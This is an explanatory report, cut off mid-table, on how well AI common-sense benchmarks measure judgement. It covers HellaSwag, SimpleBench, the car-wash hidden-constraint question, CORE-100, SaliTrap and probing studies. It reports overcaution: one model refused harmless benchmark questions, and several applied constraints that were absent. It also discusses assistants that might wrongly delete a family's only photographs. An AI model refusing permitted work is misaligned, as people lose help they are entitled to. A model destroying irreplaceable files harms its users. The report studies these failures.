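Of the five tests, HellaSwag comes closest to testing whether a model can judge that an outcome is implausible. Physical IQA comes closest to testing whether a model can judge that a plan defeats its own purpose, as when someone keeps pushing and breaks the yolk. None of the five was designed to test whether a model can tell that an outcome is morally wrong.

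### Scoring an answer the model never writes

Researchers could ask a model to write down its choice, but small models often ramble or ignore the instructions. Many researchers instead give the model the question and compare the log-probabilities of the possible answers. For Alex and the spilled food, the calculation might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability of each word | Log-probability | Average per word |
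|---|---|---|---|
| mop up | 0.05, 0.4 | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| taste the food | 0.002, 0.5, 0.3 | −8.1 | −2.7 |
| run around in the mess | 0.004, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | −8.3 | −1.7 |

The model chooses "mop up" when researchers score the answers by total log-probability, but switches to "run around in the mess" when they correct for length by using the average log-probability per word, because the end of that phrase is easy to guess once it has begun. The model's score therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of scoring method, which has nothing to do with common sense.

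Some answers are also common whatever the question. A model asked how a speaker feels may favour "happy" over "wistful" before it has read anything about the speaker. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that the answer gets when "N/A" replaces the question:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "N/A")

The result measures how much the question itself raised the probability of the answer.

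### How models caught up, and what was wrong with the tests

In a 2016 contest on Winograd-style sentences, the best program scored 58%, while guessing would have scored about 50%. By the end of 2019, a language model trained on WinoGrande scored 90% on the original Winograd challenge.

Models approached human scores on the newer tests almost as quickly as on the older ones. The best models scored below 48% on HellaSwag when it came out. By 2021 UNICORN, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, had reached 94% on HellaSwag, 90% on Physical IQA, 87% on WinoGrande and 83% on Social IQA. People score about 85% on Social IQA and about 95% on the others.

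Some of this success came from surface cues. In 2025, Chizhov and colleagues replaced the HellaSwag scenes with meaningless filler text and found that models still chose the same ending as before more than 65% of the time. Without the scene, the models could not have been working out what would happen in it.

The questions and answers in commonly used tests are on the internet, so a model may also have read them in training. To check this, a group that included Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans of the University of Antwerp reworded WinoGrande in 2025. Every model they tested did worse on the new version, called WinoWhat. However, they found little sign that models had memorised the original, so leaked answers are probably not the main reason for the drop.

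Other questions have doubtful official answers. Palta and colleagues asked people in 2024 to rate how plausible each option was in a sample of questions from Social IQA and a similar test. For more than a fifth of the questions, the option people found most plausible was not the official answer, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

### Whether the scores predict anything else

Several groups have repaired these tests by removing or rewording bad items. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether the original or repaired versions help predict how models do on other tasks. If HellaSwag measures common sense, a model that beats another on HellaSwag should usually beat it on other tasks that need common sense.

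One study tested 23 models with downloadable weights from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. It used WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Physical IQA and Social IQA, plus a revised version of each. The revised WinoGrande, called WinoWhat, and the revised Physical IQA reword the questions. GoldenSwag, the revised HellaSwag, keeps only about 1,500 of some 10,000 items, and the revised Social IQA keeps about 1,300 of 2,000.

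Gevers and Daelemans then ran the models on eight further tests, which they call downstream tasks, and scored all of them by log-probability. The last column shows whether common-sense scores helped predict results for a model family not used in making the prediction.

| Task | What the model must work out | Items | Did the scores help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone wrongly believes after missing an event | 192 | Yes |
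| TRIP | Which story is physically possible | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | A little |
| Implicature | What a speaker suggests without saying it | 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Yes, on the only measure used |
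| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm someone is using | 100 | No |

A model might score high on a common-sense benchmark because it is good at everything. To separate general ability from common sense, Gevers and Daelemans added three control tests that should not need much common sense, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and a mixture of algebra, logic and college mathematics.

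They first compared the order in which each pair of tests ranked the models. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, where 1 would mean the same order. But clear positive correlations were mostly confined to False Beliefs, TRIP and, less consistently, sarcasm. Some of the correlations with Implicature were negative. On average, a model's rank differed by about six places between a common-sense test and a downstream task, and the two top-three lists usually had about one model in common.

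None of the remaining correlations was statistically significant after adjusting for each model's size, family and control scores. But 23 models are too few to separate so many influences, so this result does not prove that the benchmarks measure only general ability.

Their other analysis was kinder to the benchmarks. They fitted a formula to five families, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this for each family. They measured success with

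R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula did no better than predicting the average score for every model. For accuracy on False Beliefs, size and control scores alone gave an R² of about −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average. Adding common-sense scores raised it to 0.48. On TRIP, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. These are the best results from several combinations of benchmarks, so they slightly overstate the predictive value of the common-sense scores, and six families is a small sample. Still, the common-sense scores provided some information about those two tasks that general ability did not.

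Removing bad questions makes a test fairer but not necessarily more useful for choosing a model. The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Most ranked the models in nearly the same order as before. WinoWhat changed the order, but its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, far below WinoGrande's.

The names of the benchmarks were not much of a guide to which tasks they would predict either. Overall, Gevers and Daelemans found that benchmarks matched to a task by subject, as Social IQA is to social tasks and Physical IQA to physical ones, had weaker correlations with it than mismatched ones. So a company could not safely use Social IQA to decide which model will best understand an upset customer.

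TRIP is the most relevant of the eight tasks to judging outcomes, because the model has to follow what each action does to the objects in a story and notice when something impossible happens. The older benchmarks help predict performance on TRIP, which is slight evidence in their favour. But TRIP is also a multiple-choice test much like HellaSwag and Physical IQA, so the older benchmarks may not predict how well a model handles a long task on someone's computer.

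The downstream tasks may explain some of the failures. CEI has only 31 items, so a model that gets 60% could easily have got 50% or 70% on another set of similar questions, and no benchmark could predict such a noisy score well. All the models also date from 2022 to 2024, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and nine of the 23 had no post-training to follow instructions. The results are weak evidence of how well the same benchmarks would rank the best models of late 2026, which are much stronger and would mostly score near the top.

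Some evidence suggests that current models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. These two are roughly level on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the tasks. The index covers far more than common sense, so this is a warning about benchmarks in general.

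### SimpleBench and the human baseline

Newer tests use questions that are easy for people and were hard for models when the designers wrote them. SimpleBench has over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. In one, Beth puts several batches of ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the model must say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the cubes have melted, although the question looks like a problem about averages.

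Each SimpleBench question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%, and a version of Claude Fable later scored 81.9%. The human baseline is 83.7%. SimpleBench's makers have crossed out a statement on their site that people outperformed every model they had tested, presumably because a model has passed the baseline.

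The human score is too imprecise for it to matter exactly when AI systems overtake it. It comes from nine people who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, answered only some of the questions. A different nine people could well have scored several points higher or lower.

The standard instructions also help the models by telling each one that it always picks "the most realistic answer", a strong hint to think about the hot pan rather than the arithmetic. A mother who asks for more disk space gives no such hint. A high score on SimpleBench shows that a model can find the catch when it has reason to look for one, but an assistant also has to suspect a catch in an ordinary request.

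### Answering correctly every time

Someone who lets an assistant delete files cares more about whether it will always make the right decision than about whether it can. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests this reliability with 136 groups of four easy questions. The questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details, such as names or the arrangement of a picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

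Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of all answers that are right. The strict score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For a question with five correct answers, this is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the group. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a group. Its usual score is 96%, but its strict score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

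These are some of the results that Kelly and colleagues report, with each model at its highest tested level of reasoning:

| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Even the weakest of the 18 models almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right. Kelly and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability and instead use it inconsistently. On average, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, often while it answered the other three questions in the group correctly. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were of this kind. If its mistakes had fallen at random,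 its strict score would have been about 70%, not 92.4%. A user could not catch these repeated mistakes by asking the same question again.

Opus 5.5's score is slightly misleading because the model refused to answer some harmless questions. Its strict score would be 4.4 points higher if refusals didn't count against it.

People might also do badly by the strict standard, but nobody has measured how they do. Four people each tried one question from every group once and got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' usual scores. That figure already leaves out questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. The designers also kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the test exaggerates how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

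Most of the remaining errors have little to do with common sense. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Only four of the 136 groups are labelled as common-sense and physical reasoning. Extra thinking time helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon did less reasoning, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

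A smaller set of errors, about 8% of the wrong answers, is more relevant. In these, the model accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail. It failed to detect that the usual answer no longer applied. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated a folder called "old backups" as disposable when the originals were gone.

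When a model misinterprets a picture, it is sometimes hard to tell whether it failed at perception or at common sense. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example from a test that the company made with Scale AI. Several people are standing around a parked aircraft with its access panels open, which suggests that they are crew preparing it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each described the people as visitors in all three attempts. The models may have missed the panels, or detected them without inferring that the people were crew. Elorian chose its examples, so they do not show how often models make this kind of error.

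### What a score says about judging outcomes

A high score on HellaSwag or Physical IQA is evidence only that the model can usually rank a sensible option above a few worse ones that someone else wrote. A low score is more informative, because a model that expects someone to run around in a mess rather than clean it up should not be trusted to manage files.

But a high score is much weaker evidence that an assistant clearing a disk would keep the family's photographs, because a benchmark item draws attention to the facts that matter. On a real disk, the sign that these are the only copies might be one line in a backup log among thousands of files. Benchmarks also usually count all mistakes equally. An assistant that is right 99% of the time will make about ten mistakes in a thousand deletions, and losing ten birthday photographs would be much worse for the family than losing ten temporary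 files.

A better test would give the model a realistic disk and the mother's request, and ask for a plan instead of offering options. In one version, the log would show that the last backup had failed. In the other, the backup would have succeeded and the folder would be safe to clear. The model would get credit only for handling both versions correctly, so a model that refused to delete anything would score zero. Paired tests such as CORE-100 already use this idea. The designers could also reword each pair several ways and repeat every run, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, and keep the items private so that models could not learn them.

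The test's designers would also need people to take it, both to measure how reliable people are and to remove cases on which they disagree. Separate scores for implausible, self-defeating and harmful outcomes would show which kind of judgement a model lacks. The designers should also compare the results with how the same models act as agents, for instance on the ShellBench benchmark. If models that pass the test delete as many irreplaceable files as models that fail it, the test can't help a family decide which assistant to trust.

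## Whether models notice the unstated fact that makes an answer wrong

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*), but the user needed to drive because the car had to be there to be washed.

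The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out an otherwise attractive answer. In the family's request for disk space, the hidden constraint was that the largest folder held the only copies of their photographs. The car-wash question draws attention to the distance rather than the car. The question spread quickly, and IBM described two reactions to it. Sceptics took the answers as proof that AI is not very intelligent, while defenders blamed the question for leaving too much out.

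### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, tested models from all the large developers through Opper, a company that sells access to them. He asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and, oddly, the older and lighter Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Thirty-three were wrong every time.

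Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar model first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than the car does. In the ten later runs, it made much the same argument but recommended walking. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

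People did worse than Wunderlich expected. Rapidata, a company that collects human answers online, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. GPT-5 was about as reliable, as it was right seven times out of ten, and seven other models did better.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News disputed the human figure in felix089's thread *“Car Wash” test with 53 models*. One objected that nobody had screened out people who tap the first button they see, or asked people to explain their answers. Careless answers could explain much of the result, but if careless people tapped at random, they would have to make up more than half the sample to produce 28.5% wrong answers. A smaller share would be enough if they mostly tapped the wrong button.

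Others objected to the question because people rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a cooperative listener may assume that the car is already at the car wash, or ask where it is. Rapidata itself called it a trick question. The 71.5% is therefore a reasonable comparison for models choosing between the same two answers, but a poor guide to how many people would actually leave their car at home when going to wash it.

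The same excuse might apply to some of the models. When one commenter added a hint that the question was a trick, a version of Grok that had scored zero out of ten said to drive, but the hint did not help Claude Haiku. Another commenter, on felix089's thread, switched on GPT-5.2's "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before replying, and got ten right answers out of ten. GPT-5.2 had scored zero with the default settings that Wunderlich used. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that some models had the necessary knowledge and did not use it.

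Researchers who favour explicit knowledge can easily write down the missing inference. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) does so by working backwards from the goal:

1. Something must wash the car.
2. Only a car wash can do that.
3. Whatever washes the car must be in the same place as the car.
4. The car is now with its owner, not at the car wash.
5. Any successful plan must therefore move the car, so the owner should drive.

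A program with these rules would get the answer right at any distance. But somebody has to supply the rules, and the fact in step 4 is not in the question either, so the wider frame problem remains.

### Why a right answer is ambiguous

A model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash might answer "drive" because it has recognised that the car must come along, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to this sort of question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these two kinds of model give different answers only when the hidden constraint is absent. If the owner wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that checks whether the car is needed will answer "walk", while one that has learned the safe answer will still answer "drive".

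They therefore test models with pairs of questions that are almost identical. In one pair, they change the word "couch" to "lamp". Suppose the choice is between carrying the thing home and fetching a van. A couch is far too heavy to carry, so the van is the right choice, but nobody needs a van for a lamp. A model can respond to such a pair in four ways:

| Couch | Lamp | What the model has done |
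|---|---|---|
| Van | Carry | Followed the constraint |
| Van | Van | Applied the constraint where it was absent |
| Carry | Carry | Missed the constraint |
| Carry | Van | Got both the wrong way round |

A test that asks only about the couch gives full marks for both of the first two rows. To separate them, Li and colleagues measure selectivity, which is how far a model's choice changes when the hidden constraint is removed:

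S = P(cautious choice | constraint holds) − P(cautious choice | constraint removed)

The cautious choice is the one that allows for the constraint, such as the van. Across 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 made the cautious choice 92% of the time when the constraint held and 31% of the time when it did not:

S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

A model that always fetched the van would get every couch question right, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0. An assistant that refused to delete any file would also have a selectivity of 0, even though it would be right whenever a file should be kept.

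Selectivity (S) also gives a fairer accuracy score, (1 + S)/2, which counts both halves of each pair equally. GPT-5.4 scores about 81% on this measure, 11 points below its score on the questions where the constraint held.

### How the answer changes with distance

Li and colleagues also examined the car-wash question more closely, using seven models with downloadable weights. They did not let the models write an answer. Instead, they added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible next words:

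s = log P(WALK) − log P(DRIVE)

A score above zero means the model prefers walking. The score was calculated at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then at the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If the need for the car decided the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. It didn't in six of the seven models. These are the results for two of them:

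| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | First tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" more than 100 times the probability of "drive", even for the car wash. The hidden constraint shortened the distance over which the model favoured walking, compared with a trip for coffee, but it should have ruled out walking altogether. In all seven models, the scores for walking fell with distance in a similar way for the car wash and the coffee shop (the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97), though the car-wash scores started lower.

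GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so a single question would suggest that it understood the problem. Li and colleagues attribute its success to a weak preference for walking in general. It barely preferred walking even when the trip was 10 metres for coffee, so little was needed to shift it towards driving. Wunderlich's test supports their doubts about whether the model understood, because it chose driving only once in ten tries when it had to give a reason.

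The curve's position is stronger evidence than its shape. Six models start on the wrong side of zero, which is a mistake. A falling score is not a mistake in itself, because someone who knows that the car must be there can still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than about driving 10 metres. Measuring the next word also captures a snap judgement, and a model that reasons before it answers might do better.

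Li and colleagues got similar curves for filling a car with petrol and for replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop. The tyre example is doubtful, since driving on a flat can ruin the wheel and some people would sensibly walk over to ask for help. When they varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, or the price charged by a shop that could not do the job, the curves again had related shapes, but most of the models chose correctly at every value. So a constraint that only shifts the curve can still shift it enough for a model to choose correctly.

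### Which constraints models miss

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions about everyday matters such as travel, shopping and work. Each main question combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with a hidden constraint. Fourteen models averaged 84% when the constraint applied, but 62% on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be present. Stronger cues also lowered accuracy, from 84% with a weak cue to 70% with a strong one on scenarios with three versions.

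HOB cannot measure selectivity well because its paired questions differ in too many ways. Only four of 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked were close enough in length and wording. They also used a language model to grade the answers and told it what the hidden constraint was. When they later tried a similar arrangement on questions with the constraint removed, the grader made the same error it was supposed to catch. It applied the constraint anyway and marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

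They built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to avoid these problems. It has 100 pairs like the couch and the lamp, and the two halves of a pair never differ in length by more than two words. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the better action both times. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing one of two options, so no grader had to interpret the replies. Some of the results were:

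| | Cautious when the constraint holds | Cautious when it is removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human reference, and the margin is too small to be meaningful. The human score is also inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions and so removed those on which people disagreed. The best models score close to people on this test, which suggests that they can handle at least some unstated facts.

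All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, but it made the cautious choice in nearly a fifth of the cases that did not call for it. It ranked first on the questions where the constraint held but fourth on selectivity. For an assistant with access to a family's files, missing a constraint is much more serious, because it can lead the assistant to destroy the family's photographs, while an unnecessary question about a folder wastes a few seconds. Excess caution can still do harm, since people stop reading questions that come too often.

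The average hides one kind of constraint that models do often miss. Li and colleagues divide hidden constraints into five kinds and report these error rates across the ten models:

| What the constraint concerns | Example | Missed when real | Applied when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 7.7% | 20.6% |
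| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 0.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | The petrol station does not repair tyres | 0.4% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 0.3% | 28.0% |

The average model chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, even though the car has to be there. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of all its answers about presence, although it never missed a constraint of the last three kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right when the constraint held, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that leading models have not solved the car-wash problem is too sweeping. CORE-100 also has only 16 presence pairs.

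Nobody has established why presence is so difficult. One possible reason is that people rarely write down facts as obvious as that a car must be at the car wash or that horses have heads, but often complain about closed shops. This would fit the old argument for entering such facts by hand. But Li and colleagues found that stating the constraint helped most in the models that had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout gained 16 percentage points more from a clause that stated the constraint than from an irrelevant clause of similar length.

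### Salience bias

The short distance in the car-wash question stands out. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to calculate with such details while overlooking what the task requires "salience bias". They built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under the sea, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include plenty of numbers, so they look like ordinary planning problems. A model passes if it identifies the impossibility and does not supply a plan.

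Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models but avoided only 54.8% of the traps. Eight models avoided fewer than 30%. Models did worse as the number of figures in the request went up. However, Wu and colleagues had an AI system rewrite the requests until a strong model failed on them, and kept only those requests. The low scores show that such traps exist, but they do not measure how often a model would fall into one in daily use.

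Models also rank differently on SaliTrap than on CORE-100. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, while GPT-5.4, second from last on CORE-100, avoided 41.2%. Choosing between two options when one is sensible seems quite different from telling a customer that the whole plan is hopeless.

In many failures, the model recognised the problem and gave useless advice anyway. Wu and colleagues say that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, complied in 86.2% of the cases where it had recognised a trap, but that figure leaves out the cases where it recognised the trap and refused. When these are included, the rate calculated from their own numbers is about 56% for GLM-5.1 and about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

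Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant common sense but that the wording of the task suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had recognised the trap but complied anyway, then either revealed the trap or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding story. Each model then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is limited evidence for their claim, because the models had already identified the trap in their original replies. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on traps the models had missed completely, where it is unclear whether they had the relevant knowledge.

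### Prompts that help with one question

If a model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it, better instructions alone might fix the problem. Jo, an independent researcher, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 tries without special instructions. When Jo told it to use STAR, a method for answering interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result, it chose driving in 17 of 20 tries. It chose driving only six times when Jo instead gave it facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway.

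Jo thinks the "task" step made the difference. In the 17 successes, the model wrote that the task was to get the *car* to the car wash, and in the three failures it wrote about getting the *person* there. Once the model has written that the car must travel, "drive" follows easily. The facts about the driveway were also available, but nothing made the model use them to choose.

The improvement did not carry over to a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeated the test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100 with the short STAR instructions alone. Jo then put the same STAR steps inside an interview-coaching program's instructions, which were more than 60 lines long and also asked for specifics first, exact figures and brief answers. There, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in six of 20 with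 another.

In a separate trial with the coaching program, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the STAR steps, wrote that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo concludes that the longer instructions made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. That explains this reply well, but not the 20 failures with the first profile, where no reply mentioned that the car had to be there. In those failures, the longer instructions seem to have prevented the model from noticing the constraint at all. Jo also tested only one question and did not ask it of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have answered correctly without help.

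Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time in Wunderlich's test, but one Hacker News commenter similarly found that it recommended walking in the Claude app until they switched off the stored memories and personal details that the app adds to each conversation. An assistant on a family computer would have a lot of this material in its context.

Jo never asked about a trip where walking was the right answer, such as going to buy the gift card, so the STAR instructions might simply have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Wu and colleagues' work on prompts has the same weakness. They report that a model avoided far more traps when told to check first whether a task was feasible, but every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that had only become more likely to object to any request would also improve.

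Most of the benefit of prompting disappeared when Li and colleagues tested it on both halves of their pairs. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. They also asked models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. This made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test without the second half of each pair would have shown almost no change.

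### Newer models, and what would settle the question

These experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, from September 2026, says that leading models still often recommend walking, but gives no figures for this. Within companies, newer models tended to do better. Claude Opus 4.5 never got the car-wash question right in Wunderlich's test, and Opus 4.6 always did. Wunderlich published the results four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for Opus 4.6 to have learned the answer from the publicity. On SaliTrap, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by about ten points.

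Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 test of easy questions covers current models, but few of its questions resemble the car wash question, so it is weak evidence of how often the newest models miss a hidden constraint. The car wash question itself can no longer measure this, because the training data of any model trained since February probably contains the answer many times.

A model that reasons from a hidden constraint should change its answer when the constraint disappears, but not for irrelevant reasons. Researchers could test this on the family's disk by varying the size of the photograph folder from one gigabyte to 500, much as Li and colleagues varied the distance. If the folder holds the only copies, the assistant should leave it alone at every size. If there is a good backup, it should be willing to clear the folder. An assistant that protected the only copies at ten gigabytes but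 deleted them at 300 would be weighing their loss against free space, even if each answer seemed sensible on its own.

The result would be more convincing if it held for new pairs, inside long instructions, and without any hint of a catch. Even then, good answers would not show how the model arrived at them, so Li and colleagues suggest using pairs like theirs to examine models' internal states.

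## What models represent internally about implausible and harmful events

An assistant that leaves the photographs alone may represent internally that no backup exists, or it may just be cautious about large folders. Researchers can look inside the network to tell which. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to test what information they contain.

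### How a probe works and what it can miss

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect requests that people have labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0).
2. Give each request to the model and record its activations, x, at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, x is a list of 4,096 numbers.
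3. Choose a weight for each number, and a constant b, so that p = σ(w · x + b) comes as close as possible to y.
4. Keep the weights fixed and test the probe on new requests.

Here w · x means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 gives p ≈ 0.88. The probe does not change the language model. Researchers often report the probe's AUC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

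A probe with a high AUC may have learned the distinction by itself instead of finding it in the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave probes control tasks, in which the labels mean nothing. For example, a researcher might assign each word a random grammatical category, so that "dog" always counts as a verb. A trustworthy probe should do much better on the real labels:

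margin = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Hewitt and Liang call this margin "selectivity", but it is unrelated to the selectivity of a model's choices on paired questions.

Comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random categories is an imperfect check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that got about 94% of the real categories right and 74% of the random ones. By this measure, it seemed the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. One likely reason is that a network records which word it is processing, so a probe can look up any label that goes with that word.

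Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so researchers also need causal interventions. A common kind, called steering, adds a multiple of some direction v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

If the vector v represents the model's estimate of harm, adding it to the model's activations should make the model treat a cake recipe as dangerous, and subtracting it should make the model treat a bomb as harmless. Adding any large enough vector will disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random vectors of the same length.

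### Surprise at impossible videos

Video models can be tested without a probe, using the violation-of-expectation test from developmental psychology. Psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes, but in one it never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, they presumably expected something else.

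Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave the test to V-JEPA, a video version of LeCun's architecture. LeCun is one of the paper's authors. V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. During the test, it predicts the representation of the next few frames, and the researchers measure how wrong it was:

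surprise = distance between Pred(frames so far) and Enc(frames that follow)

V-JEPA gets a pair of videos right if its surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple animated scenes, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other benchmarks. It was good at detecting objects that vanished while out of sight, but on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other.

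Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video identified impossible videos better than chance, although nobody had given V-JEPA a rule that balls continue to exist behind screens or labelled any video as impossible. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. But these two models had to answer in words, so they may have failed partly because their answers did not reflect what their networks represented.

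A harder benchmark removed most of V-JEPA's advantage. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made four videos of each scene. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. If the brick is there, the ball should hit it and change course. If it isn't, the ball should roll straight on. Each path the ball takes is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, and a model cannot succeed by recognising a suspicious-looking movement. The scenes are also more realistic, and objects stay hidden for longer. Bordes and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

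| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
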